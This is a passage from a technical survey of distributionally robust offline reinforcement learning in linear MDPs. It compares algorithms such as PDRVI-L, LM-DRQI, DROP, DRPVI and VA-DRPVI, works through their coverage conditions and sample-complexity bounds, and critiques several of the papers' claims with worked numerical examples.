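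A state-action pair with feature weights 0.6 and 0.4 has next-state probabilities of 0.42, 0.52 and 0.06 and an expected value of 6.8. The worst case moves 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst one, which lowers the value to 5.8. A linear function that equals 7 and 4.5 on the unmixed pairs must equal $0.6\times7+0.4\times4.5=6.0$ on this pair, so no linear function fits all three worst-case values.

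Computing the worst case for each logged pair and fitting a linear function to the results, as Tamar, Xu and Mannor did in 2013, can reverse the ranking of actions. Let $x$ be a pair's weight on the first factor, and suppose the log contains only pairs with $x$ between 0 and 1/7. The value-10 state then has a probability of at most 0.1, so the worst case removes it entirely and takes the rest of the 0.1 from the value-5 state. The worst-case values therefore lie exactly on the line $4.5-0.5x$. At $x=1$, the line gives the unmixed first factor a value of 4.0, although its robust value is 7, so the learner ranks the first factor below the second. *Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2022) gives a one-step example of the same reversal with KL sets and a continuous range of actions.

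### One set per factor

Feature-wise rectangularity, also called d-rectangularity, puts the uncertainty set around each factor instead:

$$\mathcal P=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\nu'_i\;:\;D(\nu'_i,\nu_i)\le\sigma\ \text{for every } i\Big\}$$

The worst case may be chosen separately for each factor. Because the weights $\phi_i$ are non-negative, the lowest expectation for any pair comes from the lowest expectation for each factor:

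$$(\mathcal TQ)(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\Big(\theta_i+\gamma\min_{D(\nu',\nu_i)\le\sigma}\mathbb E_{\nu'}[V]\Big)$$

The result is again linear in the features. In the example, the factor values fall from 8 and 5 to 7 and 4.5, so the expectation for the mixed pair falls from 6.8 to 6.0. The update needs only $d$ minimisations, however many pairs there are.

This argument fails if a feature is negative. A state-action pair with a negative weight on some factor has its worst case where that factor's expectation is highest, but pairs with positive weights have theirs where it is lowest, so no single distribution is the worst case for all of them.

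For total variation and KL, a feature-wise set lies inside the pair-wise set of the same radius, because if each distribution moves by at most $\sigma$, their mixture also moves by at most $\sigma$. The feature-wise set therefore protects against fewer models, and it leaves out the one that lowers the mixed pair to 5.8. Wang, Shi and Chi (2024) point out in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* that the two kinds of set are the same when each pair has its own feature.

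### Regression in place of counting

The starting point for both robust algorithms is the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues, which addresses sampling error and partial coverage but assumes unchanged dynamics. It works on $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, from the last step to the first. At each step it fits the reward plus the estimated next-state value by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small term that pulls the coefficients towards zero:

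$$\hat w=\Lambda^{-1}\sum_t\phi_t\,\big(r_t+\hat V(s'_t)\big),\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_t\phi_t\phi_t^\top$$

where $\phi_t$, $r_t$ and $s'_t$ are the features, reward and next state of record $t$. The method then subtracts $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ from the estimate, with $\beta$ of order $dH$.

In a tabular problem, $\Lambda$ is diagonal and each entry is a pair's count plus one, so the penalty is $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)+1}$. In general, the square root depends on how much information the whole log contains about a pair. Suppose the log has 100 records that use only the first factor and 25 that use only the second. A pair with weights 0.6 and 0.4 on the two factors never appears in the log, but its $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ is about 0.0097, the same as for a tabular pair with 102 visits.

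The coverage condition compares the log with the features that the best policy $\pi^\star$ meets:

$$\Lambda\;\succeq\;I+c_{\text{joint}}\,N\,\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[\phi\phi^\top]$$

Here $A\succeq B$ means that $x^\top Ax\ge x^\top Bx$ for every vector $x$, so the log must be informative in every direction of feature space that $\pi^\star$ uses. The loss is then at most of order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt N$. Jin and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which its loss is not much below the sum of $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ along the path of $\pi^\star$. Their upper bound is larger than this sum only by the factor $\beta$.

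### Learning under changed dynamics

Ma and colleagues address changed dynamics and sampling error together. They put a KL set with mismatch radius $\sigma$ around each factor, so the worst case for factor $i$ is

$$w_i=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{-\lambda\log m_i(\lambda)-\lambda\sigma\big\},\qquad m_i(\lambda)=\mathbb E_{\nu_i}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]$$

The difficulty is that the log contains draws from mixtures, not from single factors. But the average of $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$ after a pair is $\sum_i\phi_i(s,a)\,m_i(\lambda)$, which is linear in the features, so regression can recover the $m_i$. The algorithm starts from $V=0$ after the last step and does the following at each earlier step:

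1. Regress the logged rewards on the features to get $\hat\theta$.
2. For a trial value of $\lambda$, regress $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}-1$ on the features to get coefficients $\hat m_i(\lambda)$.
3. For each factor, find the $\lambda\ge\lambda_0$ that maximises $-\lambda\log(1+\hat m_i(\lambda))-\lambda\sigma$, and call the maximum $\hat w_i$.
4. Set $Q(s,a)=\sum_i\phi_i(s,a)(\hat\theta_i+\hat w_i)-b(s,a)$, keep the values within the possible range, and pick the action with the highest $Q$.

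For data that explore every feature well, Ma and colleagues leave out the penalty and call the method DRVI-L. For partial coverage they use

$$b(s,a)=g\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\sqrt{(\Lambda^{-1})_{ii}}$$

with a scale $g$ that depends on $d$, $H$ and $\lambda_0$, and call it PDRVI-L.

Ridge regression pulls the coefficients towards zero when data are scarce. Without the shift by 1 in steps 2 and 3, this could bring $m_i$ close to zero, and taking its logarithm would make the value huge. Subtracting 1 in step 2 and adding it back in step 3 means the pull is towards $m_i=1$ instead, which corresponds to next states with zero value. The estimate can still be negative, in which case it has no logarithm, so Ma and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say the shift keeps the estimate valid however poor the regression is. For example, suppose half of a large dataset uses only the first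 factor and half uses both equally. If $e^{-V/\lambda}$ averages 0.90 in the first half and 0.44 in the second, the estimate for the second factor is about $2\times0.44-0.90=-0.02$.

With partial coverage, the main term of the loss is of order

$$\lambda_0\big(e^{H/\lambda_0}-1\big)\,\frac{d^{3/2}H}{\sqrt N}$$

As in the early tabular bounds for KL sets, the exponential comes from the logarithm, which magnifies errors when $m_i$ is small. With $H=10$, the factor in front of the fraction is about 22,000 for $\lambda_0=1$ and 17 for $\lambda_0=10$. As $\lambda_0$ grows, the factor approaches $H$ and the rate becomes that of Jin and colleagues. The learner has to know $\lambda_0$ in advance, which Blanchet and colleagues also assume for feature-wise KL sets. Later work has better rates. For total variation sets, the number of episodes needed by the method of Wang, Shi and Chi grows with $d^2$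 instead of $d^3$ and has no exponential factor.

For well-explored data, Ma and colleagues give a loss that grows only with $\sqrt d$, but they treat the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top]$ under the data as a constant. When features are non-negative and sum to one, their squares sum to at most one. The $d$ eigenvalues therefore also sum to at most one, and the smallest cannot exceed $1/d$. In ordinary regression the error grows with one over the square root of that eigenvalue, so including this dependence would turn $\sqrt d$ into at least $d$. Jin and colleagues include the $1/d$ in their condition for well-explored data.

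### Telling the factors apart

The partial-coverage theorem of Ma and colleagues needs a separate condition for each feature $i$:

$$\Lambda\;\succeq\;I+c_{\text{feat}}\,N\,d\;\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[\phi_i^2]\,\mathbf 1_i\mathbf 1_i^\top$$

where $\mathbf 1_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The log must determine each factor that the best policy uses at least as well as $c_{\text{feat}}Nd\,\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[\phi_i^2]$ records of that factor alone would. Ma and colleagues don't state which transition model the expectation refers to. Wang, Shi and Chi take the worst case over the whole uncertainty set in their bound, as Shi and Chi do in the tabular case.

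When there are too many states to count, covering the right state-action pairs is no longer enough. For example, suppose a pair mixes two factors equally. One log might contain equal numbers of records of each factor alone, while another contains only the mixed pair.

| Log | Records | Whole-pair error, $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ | Sum over features, $\sum_i\phi_i\sqrt{(\Lambda^{-1})_{ii}}$ |
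|---|---|---|---|
| Each factor alone | 100 | 0.099 | 0.140 |
| Each factor alone | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| Only the mixed pair | 100 | 0.099 | 0.714 |
| Only the mixed pair | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.707 |

Jin and colleagues' penalty is proportional to the whole-pair error and falls equally fast for both logs. The feature-wise penalty hardly falls when the log contains only the mixture, and the feature-wise condition fails for every positive $c_{\text{feat}}$.

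This caution is justified when the dynamics change. In the earlier example, an equal mixture of the two factors has next-state probabilities of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05. The log would look the same if both factors had exactly these probabilities. With a total variation radius of 0.1 around each factor, the worst case is 5.75 for the original factors and 5.5 for the identical ones, and no amount of data on the mixed pair can distinguish the two cases. If the dynamics stay the same, the pair's expected value is 6.5 in both cases, so a learner that faces only sampling error doesn't need to distinguish them.

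### The option experiment

Ma and colleagues tested their method on an American put option, the right to sell a stock at a fixed price at any time before a deadline. They trained it on 1,000 episodes in which the price rose with probability 0.5, then tested it with different probabilities. The robust policies earned more than ordinary value iteration with the same features once the probability exceeded 0.55. The policy with a KL radius of 0.01 also did about as well as the ordinary one when the probability stayed at 0.5. That radius gives an uncertainty set that includes probabilities up to about 0.57, so the advantage began within that range.

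The experiments also varied the number of features, $d$, from 31 to 601. With limited data, fewer features gave a smaller estimation error but a poorer fit to the true values. The running time grew linearly with $d$. With 61 features and 1,000 episodes, DRVI-L finished in under 10 seconds, while the method of Tamar, Xu and Mannor took over 1,000 seconds because it solves a worst-case problem for every record. Their method was also less accurate. None of these tests compares good and poor data coverage, so they are evidence for the feature-wise set but not for the penalty.

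### A linear version of DRQI

Panaganti and colleagues extend DRQI to linear MDPs under the name LM-DRQI. Like the tabular algorithm, it addresses sampling error and partial coverage only, because its sets shrink as the log grows. It works with a discount factor and known rewards:

1. Estimate each factor by ridge regression, $\hat\nu_i(s')=\sum_t(\Lambda^{-1}\phi_t)_i\,\mathbb 1\{s'_t=s'\}$. This is a weighted list of the observed next states.
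2. Put a set of radius $\kappa_i$ around each $\hat\nu_i$.
3. Repeat the feature-wise robust Bellman update until the values settle, then pick the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

Total variation would be useless as the distance here. If next states are continuous, the estimate puts all its weight on the observed points, to which the true distribution gives probability zero, so the two are as far apart as possible however long the log is. Panaganti and colleagues use an integral probability metric instead, which compares distributions only through the value functions that could arise:

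$$D(\nu,\nu')=\sup_{V\in\mathcal V}\big|\mathbb E_\nu[V]-\mathbb E_{\nu'}[V]\big|,\qquad \mathcal V=\Big\{\max_a\phi(\cdot,a)^\top w:\ \|w\|_2\le\tfrac1{1-\gamma}\Big\}$$

The data radius is

$$\kappa_i=\frac{c\,\log\big(Nd/((1-\gamma)\delta)\big)}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{d\,(\Lambda^{-1})_{ii}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted failure probability and $c$ an unspecified constant. It depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every true factor lies in its set. The loss then adds up along the path of the best policy, as in the tabular proof.

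The coverage condition is the feature-wise one of Ma and colleagues, with the expectation taken in the nominal model. Under it, Theorem 2 states that the learned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best once the number of records exceeds the order of

$$\frac{d\cdot\mathrm{rank}\big(\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[\phi\phi^\top]\big)}{c_{\text{feat}}\,(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

The rank counts the independent directions in feature space that the best policy uses.

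### When the worst case is a penalty

The metric makes the effect of the worst case easy to bound. If $V$ belongs to $\mathcal V$, then no distribution within $\kappa_i$ of $\hat\nu_i$ can have an expectation of $V$ more than $\kappa_i$ below that of $\hat\nu_i$. So

$$\min_{\nu'}\mathbb E_{\nu'}[V]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\hat\nu_i}[V]-\kappa_i$$

and the worst case lowers $Q(s,a)$ by at most $\gamma\sum_i\phi_i(s,a)\,\kappa_i$. With factor values of 8 and 5 and radii of 1 and 0.5, the expectation for the pair with weights 0.6 and 0.4 falls from 6.8 to 6.0 at the lowest.

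As printed, $\mathcal V$ is too small for this argument in general. If each of 16 states has value $1/(1-\gamma)$ and each state-action pair has its own feature, then $w$ has length at least $4/(1-\gamma)$, four times the limit. Allowing lengths up to $\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)$ while capping the values at $1/(1-\gamma)$ should fix this, though it would add a logarithmic factor.

When the bound holds with equality for every factor, LM-DRQI is an LCB method whose penalty has the same form as that of PDRVI-L. Equality can fail for two reasons:

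- **The value function is small.** If $V$ could double and still belong to $\mathcal V$, the worst case can lower its expectation by at most $\kappa_i/2$. A constant $V$ has the same expectation under every distribution, so the worst case doesn't lower it at all.
- **The factor has nowhere worse to go.** If no next state is worth less than 4.8, the second factor cannot fall from 5 to 4.5, and the expectation for the mixed pair stops at 6.12.

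In both cases the set is less cautious than the penalty. But computing the exact minimum over the set means searching over all distributions on a huge state space, subject to a constraint for every function in $\mathcal V$. Panaganti and colleagues give no procedure for this and suggest the regression of Ma and colleagues. Subtracting $\kappa_i$ directly is simpler, and the proof still works because it only needs each factor's value to be a lower bound with an error of at most $2\kappa_i$. Panaganti and colleagues tested only the tabular algorithm, so their experiments don't show whether the set does better than the penalty in practice.

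### The claimed saving of √d

Panaganti and colleagues compare Theorem 2 with the bound of Jin and colleagues, rewritten for discounted problems:

$$\text{Jin: }\;d\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{rank}}{c_{\text{joint}}(1-\gamma)^4N}}\qquad\qquad\text{LM-DRQI: }\;\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{rank}}{c_{\text{feat}}(1-\gamma)^4N}}$$

If the two coverage constants are equal, LM-DRQI's loss is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Panaganti and colleagues claim this for linear MDPs in which the matrix $\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[\phi_i^2]\,\mathbf 1_i\mathbf 1_i^\top$ is the same for every feature $i$. But this matrix can be nonzero only in row $i$, column $i$, so the matrices for two different features are equal only if both are zero. The best policy would then visit only state-action pairs whose features are all zero. That is impossible when the features sum to one, so no such MDP with two or more features exists.

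The saving disappears in tabular problems. The joint condition requires $\mu(s,a)\ge c_{\text{joint}}\,d^{\star}(s,a)$ for every state-action pair, where $d^\star$ is the occupancy of the best policy, and the feature-wise condition requires $\mu(s,a)\ge c_{\text{feat}}\,d\,d^{\star}(s,a)$. The largest possible $c_{\text{feat}}$ is therefore $c_{\text{joint}}/d$, which makes the two bounds identical. With 16 states and 4 actions, both bounds require 256 times as many records as the theorem for tabular DRQI.

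Before the coverage conditions enter the proofs, LM-DRQI's penalty has a smaller multiplier than the one used by Jin and colleagues. They multiply the whole-pair error by a factor of order $d$, while LM-DRQI multiplies the sum over features by a factor of order $\sqrt d$. If a pair uses only one feature, the two error measures are equal, so LM-DRQI's penalty is smaller by a factor of order $\sqrt d$. If a pair mixes all $d$ features equally and the log has equally many records of each feature alone, the sum over features is $\sqrt d$ times the whole-pair error, so the two penalties are of the same order. If the log contains only mixtures, LM-DRQI's penalty can be far larger.

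The multiplier is smaller because LM-DRQI's value functions have fewer parameters, not because of the minimax objective. Both proofs have to control the regression error for every value function the algorithm might produce. LM-DRQI's value functions depend on $d$ weights, while those of Jin and colleagues also depend on the $d\times d$ matrix in their penalty. Jin and colleagues note that using separate parts of the data for separate steps improves their factor of $d$ as well.

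Theorem 2 also covers fewer problems than it seems to. It assumes that $\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[\phi_i\phi_j]\,\mathbf 1_i\mathbf 1_j^\top$ is positive semi-definite for all $i$ and $j$. For two different features, this means that $x_ix_j\,\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[\phi_i\phi_j]$ is never negative, whatever the signs of $x_i$ and $x_j$, so the expectation must be zero. Read literally, the theorem covers only problems in which the best policy never meets a mixed pair. The argument still works without this assumption if the rank is replaced by the number of features that the best policy uses.

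### What the features have to satisfy

Both methods take the features as given and require them to be non-negative, with the same $d$ factors describing every pair. Ma and colleagues examine the case where this is only approximately true, and each real next-state distribution is within a distance $\xi$ of a linear one, measured by the sum of absolute differences. The loss then contains a term $H(H-1)\xi/2$ that more data cannot remove. With $H=10$ and $\xi=0.01$, this term is 0.45 out of a possible 10. Another term contains $\xi$ multiplied by the exponential factor. The theorem divides this term by $\sqrt N$, but the summary that follows it does not. It is safer to rely on the summary, because an error in the model doesn't shrink as the log grows.

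The estimated factors also need not be valid probability distributions. If the robot falls on 10% of the logged steps that use only the first factor and on 4% of those that mix both equally, regression estimates the second factor's fall probability at about −2%. LM-DRQI can handle this because its set can still contain a valid distribution near the invalid estimate. A KL set cannot be centred on an invalid distribution, so Ma and colleagues estimate the averages $m_i(\lambda)$ instead of the factors.

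Assuming that rewards are known is a milder restriction. Ma and colleagues estimate rewards with one more regression, and Panaganti and colleagues say that similar uncertainty sets could cover rewards too. The nonlinearity of the worst case is harder to deal with. In *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Xu (2024) conclude that function approximation is probably harder in robust offline learning than in ordinary offline learning.

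## How close to the best possible are the linear methods?

The method of Ma and colleagues guards against both changed dynamics and sampling error, but its bound grows exponentially with the horizon. Liu and Xu also report flaws in the proofs of two of its main lemmas. Wang, Shi and Chi's DROP and Liu and Xu's DRPVI, developed independently in 2024, avoid exponential growth in the horizon by putting total variation sets around the factors. Both use a mismatch radius $\sigma$ for changed dynamics and a lower confidence bound (LCB) penalty for sampling error.

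### One update, two proofs

The two algorithms work backwards through $N$ episodes of $H$ steps and make nearly the same update:

1. For a trial cap $\alpha$, regress the capped next-state value $\min(\hat V(s'),\alpha)$ on the features to get coefficients $\hat z_i(\alpha)$.
2. For each factor, find the $\alpha$ that maximises $\hat z_i(\alpha)-\sigma(\alpha-\min_{s'}\hat V(s'))$, and call the maximum $\hat w_i$.
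3. Set $Q(s,a)=\sum_i\phi_i(s,a)(\theta_i+\hat w_i)-\beta\sum_i\phi_i(s,a)\sqrt{(\Lambda^{-1})_{ii}}$, keep it within the possible range, and pick the action with the highest $Q$.

DROP estimates the reward parameters $\theta_i$ with one more regression, while DRPVI takes them as given. Step 2 has no logarithm, so the error in $\hat w_i$ is at most the largest error in $\hat z_i(\alpha)$. Step 2 also requires the lowest value over all states. This is easy to find if the problem has a known failure state with value zero, and otherwise Liu and Xu suggest a numerical search.

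The loss depends on how well the log determines the factors that the best robust policy $\pi^\star$ uses:

$$E(\Lambda)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\sum_{h,i}\bar\phi_{h,i}(P)\,\sqrt{(\Lambda_h^{-1})_{ii}}$$

Here $\bar\phi_{h,i}(P)$ is the average weight on factor $i$ in the state-action pairs that $\pi^\star$ visits at step $h$ under model $P$. Both papers prove that the loss is at most of order $\sqrt d\,H\,E(\Lambda)$. Jin and colleagues' multiplier for ordinary learning is $dH$, because their value estimates depend on the same logged data as the regression.

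DROP removes this dependence with the subsampling scheme that Shi and Chi use for tabular problems. The scheme works state by state and discards all records of rarely visited states, so nothing is left if states rarely repeat. The sample-size results for DROP therefore require $N$ to exceed one over the probability of the rarest recorded state-action pair, which makes the burn-in sample size depend on the number of states again. Using a separate group of episodes for each step would avoid this but require about $H$ times as many episodes.

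DRPVI uses the whole log. Its proof splits the estimated value function into the true robust value function, which doesn't depend on the log, and a remainder that shrinks as the log grows. This argument works only if the log covers every feature and is very large. With 10 features, 10 steps and the best possible coverage, the theorem applies only when the log has at least about 2 billion episodes.

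### What the log has to cover

Let $G=\mathbb E_\mu[\phi\phi^\top]$ be the average feature matrix of the log at a given step. Wang, Shi and Chi define coverage as a worst-case ratio over directions in feature space. If $G$ is invertible, the ratio simplifies to

$$C_{\text{lin}}=d\,\max_{i,h,P}\;\min\big\{\mathbb E_{\pi^\star,P}[\phi_i^2],\,1/d\big\}\,(G^{-1})_{ii}$$

The cap of $1/d$ plays the same role as Shi and Chi's cap of $1/S$ in the tabular coefficient. DROP needs on the order of $C_{\text{lin}}\,d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The double-set method of Blanchet and colleagues needs $C_1d^4H^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $C_1$ is a similar coefficient without the cap or the leading $d$. Since $C_{\text{lin}}$ is at most $dC_1$, DROP needs fewer episodes by at least a factor of $d$.

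Suppose a log contains each of 10 features alone and equally often, and $\pi^\star$ uses one of them alone in some state. With a radius of 0.1, the robot reaches that state with probability at least 0.1 under some model in the set, which is enough to reach the cap, so $C_{\text{lin}}$ is 10. For $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, DROP's rate is 10 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with at least 100 million for the double set.

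For logs that cover every feature, Wang, Shi and Chi give a second rate, $dH^4/(g_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$, where $g_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ over all steps. For the same log, this rate gives only 1 million episodes, so the partial-coverage result is loose by a factor of $d$ in that case.

### Why weighting by variance saves data

Ordinary regression weights every record equally, although some next-state values are much noisier than others. Suppose a step on dry concrete is equally likely to lead to a state worth 6 or 4, and a step on wet tile is equally likely to lead to one worth 10 or 0. Both steps have an expected value of 5, but the variance is 1 on concrete and 25 on tile. A step that is half on each has a variance of 13. The log contains 100 records of each kind of step.

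The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated value for each surface, ignoring the small ridge term.

| Estimate | Dry concrete | Wet tile |
|---|---|---|
| Average of that surface's own records | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Ordinary regression on all records | 0.168 | 0.434 |
| Regression weighted by one over the variance | 0.099 | 0.412 |

For dry concrete, ordinary regression does worse than ignoring two thirds of the log, because it gives the noisy mixed records the same weight as the precise ones. It would need 2.9 times as many records to match the weighted regression.

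Weighting reduces the penalty even more. DRPVI's penalty is set as if any next-state value could vary across the whole range from 0 to $H$. With $H=10$, the error term in the penalty is $10\times0.091=0.91$ for both surfaces. With weighting, it is 0.099 for dry concrete and 0.41 for wet tile. These figures all omit the same factor of $\sqrt d$ and logarithms. Noise that occurs only on wet tile therefore no longer makes the learner avoid dry concrete.

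The learner doesn't know the variances, so VA-DRPVI, the weighted version of DRPVI, estimates them first:

1. Run DRPVI on a separate part of the data to get approximate robust values.
2. Regress these values and their squares on the features. The predicted square minus the squared prediction estimates the variance.
3. Subtract an allowance for estimation error and raise any result below 1 to 1.
4. Run the update on the remaining data, with each record weighted by one over its estimated variance. Compute the penalty from the weighted matrix, written $\Lambda_v$ here.

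The loss is then at most of order $\sqrt d\,E(\Lambda_v)$, which is never larger than $\sqrt d\,H\,E(\Lambda)$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Wang, Shi and Chi prove the same bound for their weighted version, DROP-V, but only if the number of features is at least $H^2$.

The theorem shows a benefit from weighting only once the allowance in step 3 is small, which takes on the order of $d^2H^6/g_{\min}$ episodes. For 10 features, 10 steps and the best coverage, that is a billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With that many episodes and a radius of 0.5, the bound on the loss is already about 0.006 out of a possible 10, so the theorem covers only extremely accurate policies. Weighting may well help on much smaller logs, though the theorem doesn't show this.

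### A shorter range of values

Total variation sets narrow the range of robust values, as they do in the tabular case. Liu and Xu prove the finite-horizon version:

$$\max_sV_h(s)-\min_sV_h(s)\;\le\;\frac{1-(1-\sigma)^{H-h+1}}{\sigma}$$

The right-hand side is never more than $1/\sigma$. For ten steps it is 6.5 at a radius of 0.1 and 2.0 at a radius of 0.5. A variance cannot exceed the square of the range, so VA-DRPVI needs on the order of

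$$\frac{dH^2\min\{1/\sigma^2,\,H^2\}}{g_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. At 100 steps and a radius of 0.1, this is 100 times fewer than DRPVI's rate.

Liu and Xu attribute this gain to using variance information. But $\sigma$ is given, so the learner can compute the shorter range without estimating any variances. Ordinary regression with a penalty scaled to that range instead of $H$ should achieve the same rate. Weighting would still help on records whose variance is well below the maximum.

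In a simulation, Liu and Xu compared DRPVI and VA-DRPVI with the non-robust method of Jin and colleagues. The problem has five states, 16 actions and three steps, with one state for failure and one for reaching the goal. After collecting 100 episodes with a random policy, Liu and Xu changed the transition probabilities at the first step by varying amounts, in three versions of the problem. Both robust methods held up better than the non-robust one, and VA-DRPVI did slightly better than DRPVI in most settings. However, the radius was set to 0.5 for a single factor at the first step and to zero everywhere else, which gave the learner advance information about where the change would occur. DRPVI's guarantee would require at least 12 million episodes even on a problem this small. Wang, Shi and Chi report no simulations.

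### A family of hard problems

To find out how much of the loss is unavoidable, Liu and Xu construct problems that differ only in which actions are rewarded. Each problem has a good state and a bad state, and under the nominal model the learner always stays in the state it is in. In the good state, the learner makes $d$ binary choices at each step, and each right choice adds a small amount to the reward. The right choices are unknown and differ from step to step. The rewards have random noise with variance 1, and the average reward in the bad state is zero. Only the first transition can differ from the nominal model, and the worst model moves a share $\sigma$ of its probability to the bad state.

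The lower bound follows in four steps:

1. The log contains only actions that say yes to one question or to none, so about $N/d$ records at each step bear on any one question.
2. Let $\Delta$ be the full size of a reward parameter. One answer changes the recorded reward by about $\Delta/d$, so the records cannot reliably settle the question if $(\Delta/d)^2\times N/d$ is below about 1. This allows a $\Delta$ of about $d^{3/2}/\sqrt N$.
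3. Each wrong answer costs about $\Delta/(2d)$, and there are $d$ questions at each of $H$ steps.
4. Any learner therefore gets a constant share of the $dH$ answers wrong on some problem in the family, and loses at least $d^{3/2}H/(128\sqrt N)$.

On these problems $E(\Lambda_v)$ is at most $4d^{3/2}H/\sqrt N$, so the unavoidable loss is a constant times $E(\Lambda_v)$. The result holds for radii up to 3/4 and for $N$ above the order of $d^6$, which is a million episodes for 10 features.

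The table lists the bounds on the loss for episodes of $H$ steps, up to constants and logarithms. It leaves out LM-DRQI, whose bound is for discounted problems, because none of these papers converts it to this setting. $W(\Lambda)$, the ordinary counterpart of $E(\Lambda)$, is the sum of $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ along the path of the best policy in the nominal model.

| Result | Protects against changed dynamics | Coverage | Loss in terms of the log | Simplified loss |
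|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | no | any | $dH\,W(\Lambda)$ | $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt{c_{\text{joint}}N}$ |
| Blanchet and colleagues | yes | partial | | $d^2H^2\sqrt{C_1/N}$ |
| DROP | yes | any | $\sqrt d\,H\,E(\Lambda)$ | $dH^2\sqrt{C_{\text{lin}}/N}$ |
| DRPVI | yes | every feature | $\sqrt d\,H\,E(\Lambda)$ | $\sqrt d\,H^2/\sqrt{g_{\min}N}$ |
| VA-DRPVI | yes | every feature | $\sqrt d\,E(\Lambda_v)$ | $\sqrt d\,H\min\{1/\sigma,H\}/\sqrt{g_{\min}N}$ |
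| Lower bound | yes | every feature | $E(\Lambda_v)$ | $d^{3/2}H/\sqrt N$ |

VA-DRPVI's loss is $\sqrt d$ times the lower bound, so it needs $d$ times the minimum amount of data. Liu and Xu call this minimax optimal up to a small gap, but with 100 features the method needs 100 times the minimum. The simplified losses in the last two rows are consistent with each other because $g_{\min}$ is below $1/d^3$ on the hard problems.

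### Is the robust problem really harder?

Liu and Xu think function approximation is probably harder in the robust problem because $E$ and $W$ differ in two ways. The robust bound takes the worst model in the set, and it adds up a separate error for each feature. The lower bound contains the same expression, so they conclude that neither difference is avoidable.

The hard problems are weak evidence for that conclusion. With 10 features, when five of the right answers are "yes", the sum over features is only about 1.6 times the whole-pair error, and the ratio approaches $\sqrt2$ as $d$ grows. The nominal model is the worst one for $E$, because the log determines the bad state's value more precisely than the good state's. Setting $\sigma$ to zero slightly increases the loss from wrong answers, so the family is at least as hard for an ordinary learner.

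The upper and lower bounds also make different assumptions about rewards. The hard problems used for the lower bound differ only in their noisy rewards, whereas DRPVI and VA-DRPVI take the reward parameters as given. A learner that knew these parameters could solve every problem in the family without data. Adding a regression to estimate the parameters from noisy rewards would probably fix this without worsening the rate, but the current proofs don't cover it.

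Logs that contain only mixtures provide a better argument for the claim. In the earlier example of two factors that always appear in equal shares, the pair's robust value is either 5.75 or 5.5, and no amount of data can settle which. If a well-recorded alternative has a robust value of 5.625, the learner loses 0.125 in one of the two cases, whichever action it picks. An ordinary learner doesn't have this problem, since the nominal value is the same in both cases. The robust problem is therefore strictly harder on some logs. It may be easier on logs where the factors appear separately, because the range of values is narrower.

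### Charging for distance instead of limiting it

The search over $\alpha$ for every factor at every step takes up much of the computing time. Tang, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*, remove it for two of three distances. Their method is also offline, and it appeared at the ICML conference in 2025. It has no mismatch radius. The adversary may choose any factor distributions but pays a price $\lambda$ per unit of divergence $D$ from the nominal ones, so the value of factor $i$ becomes

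$$\min_{\nu'}\big\{\mathbb E_{\nu'}[V]+\lambda D(\nu',\nu_i)\big\}$$

For the three usual divergences, this equals

- **total variation:** $\mathbb E_{\nu_i}\big[\min(V,\,V_{\min}+\lambda)\big]$
- **KL:** $-\lambda\log\mathbb E_{\nu_i}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]$
- **chi-square:** $\max_\alpha\big\{\mathbb E_{\nu_i}[V_\alpha]-\mathrm{Var}_{\nu_i}(V_\alpha)/(4\lambda)\big\}$, with $V_\alpha=\min(V,\alpha)$

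These are the dual formulas of the constrained problem with $\lambda$ fixed in advance and $-\lambda\sigma$ left out. For total variation and KL, one regression per step is now enough for all $d$ factors. Chi-square still requires a search for each factor, and total variation still requires the lowest value over all states.

Tang and colleagues' algorithm, R2PVI, subtracts the same kind of LCB penalty for sampling error as DRPVI. The KL version raises any estimated average below $e^{-H/\lambda}$ to that level, so that its logarithm is always defined. But $-\lambda\log e^{-H/\lambda}=H$, so a factor with an impossible negative estimate gets the highest possible value, and only the LCB penalty keeps the learner from favoring it.

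The new target differs from the robust value, most clearly for total variation. Take next states worth 10, 5 and 0 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If $\lambda$ is just above 10, moving probability from the best state to the worst adds more in penalty than it removes in expected value, so the adversary does nothing and the value is 8. At $\lambda=9.9$, the adversary moves all 0.7. The expected value falls to 1, and adding the penalty gives 7.93. Under a constraint of radius 0.1, the adversary would move exactly 0.1 and the value would be 7.

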